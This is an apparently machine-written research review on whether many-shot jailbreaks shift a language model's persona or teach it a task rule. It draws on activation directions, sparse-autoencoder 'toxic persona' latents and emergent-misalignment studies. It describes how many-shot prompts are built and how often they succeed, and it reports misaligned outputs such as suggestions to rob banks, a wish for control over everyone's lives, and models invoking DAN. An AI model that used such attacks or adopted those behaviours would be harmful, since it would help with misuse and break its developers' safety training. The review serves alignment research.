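# Persona Directions in Activation Space as Evidence about Many-Shot Jailbreaks

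## Many-shot jailbreaking and two explanations of it

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that tries to get a large language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse, such as requests for help with weapons. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers such requests, then puts the real request at the end. Each exchange is called a shot, or demonstration. A model that refuses after a handful of shots may answer after a few hundred.

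It is still unclear why this works. One explanation is that the model, which continues the text it is given, takes on the role of a character who gives harmful answers. Another is that it picks up a local rule such as "answer the question", much as it would pick up a translation exercise from examples, without changing its character. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the answers alone, but they imply different internal states. Researchers can measure part of the model's internal state because many character traits appear to correspond to directions in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

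### How the effect grows with the number of examples

Many-shot jailbreaking needs a long context window, the stretch of text that a model can process at once. During 2023, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the longer windows to test the effect of hundreds of examples. They shuffled harmful question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the model under attack, and added the target question.

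"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports three kinds of test. The first used requests for harmful help on subjects such as weapons and disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, with examples that always chose the malign answer. In the third, the questions were harmless, but the assistant in the examples replied with insults. Most of the experiments ran on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The personality questions were also tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B.

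The attack on Claude 2.0 did not work at all with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers to requests for harmful help was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough for the attack to work on all five models.

These success rates hide a steadier process. Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to a harmful answer, which can rise a great deal while the answer is still too unlikely to turn up in a sample. The negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over questions, followed a power law:

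−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the curve's starting height, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that more examples cannot get below. With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the quantity on the left is 8 after 1 shot, which is a probability of about 0.0003. After 4 shots it is 4, a probability of about 0.02. The probability reaches 0.14 after 16 shots and 0.61 after 256. The formula has no threshold, but someone who only counted harmful answers would see almost none for the first few shots and then an apparently sudden failure.

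The team also tested six sets of harmless questions, including trivia, logic and common sense, and performance again followed a power law in the number of examples. Anthropic wrote in its post *Many-shot jailbreaking* that this growth "seems to be a general property of in-context learning", a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The similarity is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Anil and colleagues analysed two distinct mechanisms in a simplified model and got power laws from both, so one cannot tell from the shape of a curve which mechanism produced it.

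Two kinds of safety training, supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen answers) and reinforcement learning, raised the curve's starting height, so an attacker needed more shots, but neither reduced the exponent α. This was true even when the training data included harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they learned the harmful pattern faster.

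Those models are old now, and recent ones vary widely. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four models with publicly available weights on 1,404 harmful requests, preceded by 4 to 128 examples. As the harmful share of the examples grew, compliance generally rose in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but stayed low in GPT-OSS-20B. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), GPT-5.4, a closed commercial model, complied 0% of the time when the harmful examples were in plain question-and-answer form. That work used short prompts, however, so it does not show what hundreds of examples would do.

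*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a broader survey of jailbreaks, is consistent with this. Its testers looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The survey did not examine many-shot prompts separately. Open models matter most for studying the mechanism, since outsiders can inspect a model's activations only if they have its weights.

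### Activations, directions and steering

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. This list is the activation at that layer and token. One can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a fixed vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept or trait.

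The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the average at some layer was (4, 1, 5) over many replies in a villain's voice and (1, 1, 1) over ordinary replies. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), the "villain direction" of this toy model.

The projection of an activation is its dot product with that unit vector. If a harmful question on its own produces the activation (1, 2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If the same question produces (4, 2, 3) after a hundred harmful examples, the projection is 4.8. The examples have moved the activation 3.4 units along the villain direction.

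Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 5 units to (1, 2, 1) gives (4, 2, 5), with a projection of 6.4, without any examples in the prompt. Steering can also subtract the direction. Taking 3.4 units away from (4, 2, 3) gives (1.96, 2, 0.28), which returns the projection to 1.4. The activation still differs from (1, 2, 1) because the other effects of the examples remain. Subtraction is therefore a useful test of why the model complied. If the model now refuses, the villain component was the cause, and if it still complies, something else was.

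A projection on the villain direction can rise without any change in the model's character. Suppose the toy model also has a direction for "answer the question", equal to (1, 0, 0). Moving an activation 3 units along this direction raises its projection on the villain direction by 1.8 units, because the two directions overlap. A measured rise in projection is therefore weaker evidence of a change in character than it appears, unless the researchers have checked which other directions overlap with the one they measured.

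### The persona explanation

According to the persona explanation, harmful examples make the model infer that it is playing a character who answers such requests. "Infer" here refers to probabilities. In a text where an assistant has already answered two hundred harmful questions, another harmful answer is more likely if the assistant is that sort of character.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the general theory behind it in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of human text. To predict what a politician, a forum user or a character in a novel will write next, it has to represent what such a person is like. The authors call these simulated characters personas. In their account, post-training, which turns the predictor into a chatbot, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant.

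In the formal statement of the persona selection model, pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. The post applies this to many-shot jailbreaks, describing the examples as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". Each new example adds to the evidence, and Bayesian models of in-context learning describe this accumulation mathematically.

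This wording leaves open whether the assistant who complies with all requests is malicious or just too obliging. A direction that represents evil would detect the malicious character but might miss the obliging one. The obliging character is also hard to distinguish from the rival account, since "a character who answers everything" and "a rule to answer everything" predict the same reply to almost any harmful request.

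The two explanations differ in how broadly the model's behavior changes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, define a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, one that can affect judgment, confidence and refusal on unrelated questions. One of their experiments shows why the breadth matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget a set of its own rude answers, then tested it on new prompts that asked for rudeness. The model reproduced less of the original model's wording but stayed rude. Its score for reproducing the original model's answers to the new prompts fell from 0.219 to 0.042, while its score for removal of the rudeness, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. By this standard, a shift that affects only whether the model answers harmful questions hardly counts as a persona.

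Marks and colleagues support their theory mainly with results about training. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the training raised the weight of malicious characters. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that examples of a trait in the prompt shifted activations along directions for traits such as "evil", as did system prompts and training data. This finding is relevant to many-shot jailbreaks, although those prompts show an assistant complying rather than an evil character talking. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour personas account for. They also concede that some jailbreaks, such as near-gibberish strings found by optimisation, probably exploit faults in the model without changing how it represents the Assistant.

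A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the persona selection model objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite findings. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if models fine-tuned on such code had stayed friendly, a supporter could have counted that as a success too. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked far too deliberate to be carelessness, and cited models that were trained to use archaic names for birds and began to reply as if it were the 19th century. The commenter admitted that this case was harder to explain away. The objection still applies to many-shot jailbreaks, where the persona explanation came after the effect was known, so the explanation's value depends on what it predicts beyond the compliance itself.

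### The task explanation

According to the task explanation, the model learns a local rule or format from the harmful examples, such as "answer the question", and its character doesn't change. A model that can infer "give the capital of the country" from a few word pairs can presumably infer "always answer, never refuse" from a few hundred dialogues.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed how a model might hold such a rule. Their prompts listed pairs joined by an arrow, for example countries and their capitals, and ended with a new item and an arrow. They first ran the model on the examples with a dummy item at the end and recorded the activation at the last arrow, at a middle layer. This is the task vector. Then they ran the model on a different item with no examples in the prompt and overwrote the activation at the arrow with the recorded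 one. (Overwriting, or patching, differs from steering, which adds to an activation and leaves the rest of it in place.)

Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the patched model kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the patch or the examples, accuracy was 10–20%. In another test, the prompt contained examples of one task, but the patched vector came from a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. At least for these tasks, the examples seem to act mostly through one compact summary, and the model makes little use of the original examples once it has that summary.

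*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that task vectors also form in small models trained from scratch, given suitable input formats and enough capacity. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and works like a single representative example. This conjecture fits many-shot jailbreaking rather badly. If 256 harmful examples work like one good example, it is odd that 5 had no effect on Claude 2.0. Perhaps longer prompts give a cleaner or stronger summary, or perhaps overcoming a trained refusal requires something that solving a word puzzle does not.

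These experiments differ from jailbreaks in two important ways. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token outputs, and they say that more complex cases may need more than one vector. Developers also hadn't trained the models to avoid these tasks, such as naming capitals, so the prompts had no such training to overcome.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations come apart on four kinds of evidence.

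| Evidence | Persona explanation | Task explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | As harmful shots accumulate, activations move towards directions for bad or over-compliant characters and away from the default Assistant | Activations move along a task-specific direction, and persona projections change little beyond any overlap |
| Steering | Adding a bad-character direction raises compliance without examples; subtracting it weakens the attack | Subtracting a bad-character direction leaves the attack mostly intact; adding a task vector is enough to produce compliance |
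| Traits the examples never showed | Some appear, such as hostility or deceit on unrelated questions | None appear, and ordinary questions get ordinary answers |
| Benign examples (harmless request, helpful answer) | They fit the ordinary Assistant, so they lower compliance with harmful requests or leave it alone | They raise compliance if the rule is "answer the question", and do nothing if the rule is "answer harmful questions" |

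All four tests have limitations. Harmful text in the prompt may raise a projection simply because the model is processing harmful text, so it is better to measure the projection where the model's own reply begins. Adding a direction can show only that it is able to produce compliance, not that the examples work through it. Subtracting the direction while the examples are still in the prompt tests that more directly. The test on unseen traits is probably the most informative of the four for detecting a malicious character, but it is of little use for detecting a merely obliging one, who would be polite and truthful on every other question.

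The results for benign examples count against the broad rule "answer the question", but they are consistent with a narrower rule about harmful questions. For all four of their models, Dai and Patel rejected the hypothesis that only the total number of compliant examples matters.

The behavioural findings from 2024 do not decide between the two explanations either. Anil and colleagues tried to get harmful answers about deception using examples on other subjects. Examples about discrimination alone failed, while examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. A supporter of the persona explanation can say that the varied examples point to a character with no limits, while the discrimination examples point only to a bigot. The task explanation also fits, because varied examples would teach a general rule and narrow examples a narrow one.

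Their formatting tests are a little harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. When the experimenters swapped the labels so that the harmful answers came under the user's name, the attack kept its slope and if anything became more effective, although such a prompt seems to contain no evidence about the Assistant. But they also found that, over many examples, the activations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels, so the model may well have identified which speaker was playing the assistant.

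The choice of test also matters. Of the three tests, the comparison of five models used the psychopathy questions, where every example already states a malign trait, so learning the pattern is almost the same as taking on the character. The requests for harmful help separate the two better, because a person can explain how to pick a lock without being cruel or dishonest.

Both explanations can be partly true. The task represented by a task vector could itself be "reply as this character would". A model could also learn a rule from the prompt first and shift character later, or the balance between the two effects could vary between models. If both contribute, a sensible test is to remove the persona component and measure how much of the rise in compliance disappears.

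Prompt length is a third factor, separate from what the examples teach. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length was the main factor in whether attacks succeeded. Repeated examples, and even random filler text, could get past a model's refusals. Filler contains neither a villain nor a rule, so at least some of the effect may come from safety training that holds up badly in very long prompts. Measuring how harmful examples change a model's activations therefore requires a comparison with harmless text of the same length.

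## Misaligned-persona latents found with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without researchers choosing the traits first, as they must when they subtract one average activation from another. It is a small neural network that learns to split activations into reusable parts, called latents, and researchers then work out what each latent represents. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, and found ten latents that make the model misbehave when strengthened. Several seem to represent characters, which makes them natural candidates for the bad character in the persona explanation. However, OpenAI was studying the effects of fine-tuning, not long prompts.

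### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and gives each latent a value z, which is zero for nearly all of them. The decoder has a direction d for each latent. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its latent's value and adding up the results:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here m is the number of latents and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimize the squared difference between the two sides, while allowing only a few non-zero latents per token. Under that limit, the SAE does best when each direction captures something that recurs in text, such as a language, a topic or a tone.

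Suppose an SAE for the three-number toy model has a villain latent with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), an "answer the question" latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and a chemistry latent with direction (0, 1, 0), and that b is zero. It could split the activation (4, 2, 4) into 5 units of villain, 1 of "answer the question" and 2 of chemistry. The activation's projection on the villain direction is 5.6 rather than 5, because the "answer the question" part overlaps with that direction and adds 0.6. A good SAE therefore removes some of the ambiguity of projections, but it can also lose information. If only two latents could be non-zero, this SAE would drop "answer the question" and reconstruct the activation as (3, 2, 4).

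Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be non-zero for each token. They trained it on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's base model, the version without chatbot training, using about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They chose the base model because they expected the important concepts to form in pre-training. They then applied the SAE to the chatbot.

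A commentary from Stanford reports critics' complaints that training SAEs is more art than science and that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE latents have a mixed record in steering, but report that in this case the SAE led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did.

### OpenAI's search

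Wang and colleagues wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow subject misbehaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They scored the models on 44 questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

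To find the latents responsible, they used a procedure called model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the 44 questions and computed how much each latent's average value had risen. They averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the latents by rank. Latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
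2. They picked 1,000 candidates with large rises and steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation.
3. For the 40 candidates that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects, checked that subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and read the texts on which each latent was most active.

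The limit on incoherence matters because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction makes its output incoherent, and a grader could mistake some of that output for malice.

| Latent | OpenAI's label | Text on which it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
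| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Narratives that play down something important |
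| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person |

None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 made the final list, but #573, which rose less, did. A large rise is therefore poor evidence that a latent causes the behaviour. Likewise, if the harmful examples in a many-shot prompt raise a persona latent's activation, someone still has to show that the rise affects the answer.

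### Do the latents represent characters?

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 a persona because several kinds of evidence seem to point to a consistent character. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as a transcript of wartime airmen joking about the buildings they had attacked. In real chatbot conversations, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the model to play a character without limits. When the team steered GPT-4o with it, the model's answers read like those of a comically evil character. For example, when the model was offered a single wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives.

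Some of this evidence would fit a latent for toxic language equally well. The words that the latent's direction most promotes concern killing, attacks and executions, which could reflect a violent topic as easily as a violent character. The steered answers are better evidence of a character, because the questions were about wishes, religion and history, and the malice came from the steering. There is similar evidence that three of the sarcasm latents, #89, #31 and #55, represent characters, since in chatbot conversations they are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic. The evidence is weaker for #401 and #573, which seem more like kinds of writing.

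To test whether the toxic persona would help a model predict the bad training examples, the team also steered GPT-4o with latent #10, without fine-tuning it, and measured the probability it gave to each dataset. All the datasets of wrong advice became more probable, and almost all the datasets of correct advice became less probable. The persona selection model predicts this result, but a direction for the rule "give bad advice" would also produce it. The direction also changes answers to questions that don't ask for advice, which favours interpreting it as a character.

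The study also found signs of a similar process in the written reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The team used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for incorrect answers. In their reasoning, these models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN, a character from well-known jailbreaks, and they did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct answers. It would be odd for a model that had learned only a local rule about bad advice to mention DAN, but these mentions don't prove that a persona caused the answers, and the test did not include the GPT-4o latents.

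### Steering and early warning

Steering the original GPT-4o toward any of the ten latents made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from them reduced misalignment. Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In the main experiments, the rise in its value also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, whatever the subject of the training data.

The latents did not all cause the same misbehaviour. Steering with #10 produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so it doesn't simply make answers worse. Steering with #31, one of the sarcasm latents, did produce factual errors. In a separate test, however, #10 made GPT-4o more likely to answer questions about events after its training data ended, which it could not have known about. The illegal recommendations are more relevant to many-shot jailbreaks, since the attacker usually wants correct answers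 to harmful questions. But most of the 44 questions did not call for a refusal, so these results do not show how steering changes answers to requests a model would normally refuse.

The fine-tuned models did not match any single latent either. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to raise the sarcasm latents (#31 and #55), while training on subtly wrong advice tended to raise the understatement latent (#249). Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. If these latents represent characters, fine-tuning on different data seems to raise a different mixture of them.

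Latent #10 can also rise before any misbehaviour is visible. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. When 5% of the examples were bad, #10 had risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Many-shot jailbreaking shows a similar gap, because the probability of a harmful answer rises long before one appears in a sample. A persona latent might therefore be a more sensitive measure than the model's answers. But the rise at 0% misalignment also means that #10 can increase somewhat while the model still behaves well.

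Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written text also gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, although latent #10 was not very active in them. These models had become slightly incoherent, and the team thinks this was a different effect, in which garbled text sometimes came out as malicious.

Misalignment was easy to undo. When a model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on 120 correct health answers instead cut the score to 0.5%, but latent #10 did not fall all the way back to its original level. So the latent can stay raised after most of the visible misbehaviour has gone.

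OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents that weakened most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and links several of them to helpful-assistant characters. Steering showed that these latents promote aligned behaviour. A model could therefore become misaligned by losing its usual character as well as by gaining a bad one. A study of many-shot prompts that measured only latent #10 would miss the loss.

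### Replication in open models

GPT-4o's weights are closed, so outside researchers cannot check latent #10 directly. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public weights and public SAEs: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They improved the comparison in one respect. For each subject they fine-tuned one copy of the model on harmful advice and another on good advice, and measured the difference between the two:

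Δᵢ = (average value of latent i in the harmful copy) − (average value in the good copy)

Changes that come from training on medical text of any kind largely cancel out.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17–35%. The team picked about 30 latents per model from those with the largest positive Δ, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested jailbreak characters, toxicity, manipulation or sarcasm. They then steered the aligned copies with each latent, keeping incoherence within OpenAI's 10% limit. Steering with about a fifth of these latents produced misalignment.

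| Model | Candidates that worked | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | About 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | About 27% |

The 62% comes from one latent in one model and is far above the other results. Vetter and colleagues call this latent "Harmful Jailbreak Persona". It is active on prompts meant to put the assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. When steered with it, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. The latent looks a lot like OpenAI's toxic persona. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies of Gemma 3 cut their misalignment rate from 35% to 5% for medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% for legal advice.

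The best latents in the other models are more varied. One of the strongest in Gemma 2 activates on grandiose, villainous declarations, and another on moralising about gender roles. Llama's best latent activates on propagandistic praise. These latents could equally well represent characters or styles of rhetoric.

The researchers chose the candidates partly because their descriptions sounded sinister, so the successful ones would be expected to sound sinister too. To check for this, they steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from the 200 that had risen most. On average, the best coherent misalignment rate for a random latent was 0.2% or less, compared with 2–5% for the selected ones, so a latent's meaning seems to matter. The low average for the selected latents also shows that most of them did little, even though each had risen after harmful fine-tuning.

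A further experiment suggests that a bad character has to appear in the assistant's role for fine-tuning to cause misalignment. The team searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, many of which were about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning models on these human-written texts did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material produced a misalignment rate of up to 10% while the models stayed coherent. Question-and-answer pairs made from random documents produced less misalignment, about 4% against 10% in the clearest comparison. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. Many-shot prompts also present harmful content as an assistant's answers, so they may supply the assistant role that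 the web documents lacked. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of model-written text.

### The case against a persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad behaviour spreads from the fine-tuning examples to prompts that the model represents in a similar way, rather than because fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. To test this, they averaged the model's activations for the training prompts before fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average.

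Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models' answers were more evil when the prompts were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Without fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The team reported the correlation at the best layer for each combination, which makes it look slightly stronger, but the pattern held across many layers.

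This is evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same way everywhere. It is less of a problem for OpenAI's account, in which fine-tuning raises the weight of several characters, because each character could well appear more often on prompts like the ones that brought it out.

A second result is harder to explain with a single shared persona. Li, Dai and colleagues computed a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model from differences between average activations. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered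 the rate to 1.3%.

OpenAI, in contrast, found that latent #10 rose in GPT-4o after training on both bad advice and insecure code. Both findings could be right, because they involve different models and different kinds of direction. A direction computed from averages can mix a character with the format of the training data, so the difference in format between code and advice might hide something they share. Applying an SAE to the Olmo models would help settle this.

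The third argument compares fine-tuning with prompting. The researchers made four models act evil either through a system prompt or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. They compared these with models fine-tuned on insecure code:

| Method | Average evilness (0–100) | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
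| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a persona created by a prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because they measured distances from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen. If bad behaviour spreads from examples to similar prompts, the effect of the eight examples should be tested using distance from those examples. The averages also hide large differences between models. In Olmo, the correlation for the evil system prompt was −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 for fine-tuning. So the experiment gives a reason to doubt that prompts and fine-tuning work in the same way, but it is far from showing that one involves a character and the other doesn't.

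*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment (2026)* takes a position between the two. It accepts that fine-tuning can shift a model towards darker characters, but proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. In its tests, fine-tuned models answered a repeated question less consistently, even when the assigned character stayed the same. On this view, some of the misbehaviour comes from a reduced ability to maintain any character, rather than from a shift towards a bad one.

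### Applying the latents to many-shot prompts

OpenAI selected its ten latents by looking for changes caused by fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the method as comparing a model from before a problematic fine-tuning with one from after it. A many-shot jailbreak changes only the prompt, not the model's parameters. A separate test is therefore needed to tell whether harmful examples raise the same latents or others that were not among the 1,000 candidates, such as one for an assistant that is merely too obliging.

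That test would need some changes to OpenAI's procedure. Averaging a latent over every token in the conversation would mostly measure the harmful examples themselves, so the measurement should start at the model's reply. OpenAI also trained the SAE on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while the prompts in the original many-shot experiments ran to nearly 70,000, so researchers would first have to check that the SAE still reconstructs activations accurately at that length. They could then rank all the latents by how much more they rise after harmful examples than after harmless text of the same length, and subtract the top ones to see whether the model refuses again. Only OpenAI can do this for latent #10, but anyone with enough computing power can try it on the four models that Vetter and colleagues used.

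## Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues introduced the persona-vector method in 2025. Researchers name a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), prompt a model to show it, and compute the direction that separates those answers from ordinary ones. With a sparse autoencoder, they instead get a long list of latents and have to work out afterwards what each one represents. The account below is based on later papers that restate and reuse the method, and these papers differ in some details, such as how strictly they filter the answers.

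The Assistant Axis (January 2026) applies similar arithmetic to hundreds of characters at once and measures how close a model is to its default assistant character.

### Computing a persona vector

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, which relies on system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

1. Write five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to suppress the trait.
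2. Write 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear without asking for it, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. Ask every question under every prompt. This produces 100 answers meant to show the trait and 100 meant not to.
4. Have another model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and often for coherence too. Discard the answers that did not turn out as intended.
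5. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer. Then average over the answers in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

The result is the persona vector v:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum runs over D⁺, the answers that show the trait, and the second over D⁻, the answers that do not. |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the sizes of these sets, and h(x) is the average activation over the tokens of answer x. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this formula to 53 traits.

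Suppose the toy model with three-number activations gives these five answers:

| System prompt | Average activation | Evil score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | (5, 1, 6) | 90 | Yes |
| Evil | (3, 1, 4) | 70 | Yes |
| Evil | (1, 2, 1) | 0 | No, the model refused |
| Harmless | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| Harmless | (1, 2, 1) | 2 | Yes |

The two remaining evil answers have an average of (4, 1, 5), and the harmless ones have an average of (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the persona vector, (3, 0, 4), which points along the toy model's villain direction. With the refusal left in, the difference would be about (2, 0.3, 2.7). That vector is a third shorter and points in a slightly different direction, because the refusal is averaged in with the evil answers.

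The filters vary. *Persona Matters* (2026) requires scores of at least 50 for both the intended trait and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if the one with the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. *Neural Transparency* (2025) built vectors for a small Llama model from 400 answers and applied a similar cut-off to each answer separately.

The score can be more precise than a single number from the judge. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, follow Chen and colleagues in averaging the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to 80, 0.3 to 90 and the remaining 0.2 to words, the score is (0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.8 = 83.75. They exclude an answer if the total probability of the numbers is below 0.25.

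A persona vector is specific to one layer of one model, and researchers usually pick a layer near the middle or somewhat later. Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), and then stayed almost constant. They traced most of the effect to three of that layer's attention heads (components that move information between tokens), which they named "Style Modulation Heads" because they affected style much more than factual content. An evil vector might therefore capture a villain's way of talking more than a villain's goals. The answers in a many-shot prompt can be harmful but written in a chatbot's usual polite tone, and a vector that mostly captures villainous style could miss them.

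### When persona directions form

The persona selection model holds that post-training only selects among characters learned in pre-training. If so, the directions for traits should exist before post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 of the snapshots that OLMo-3-7B's developers have published from throughout its training.

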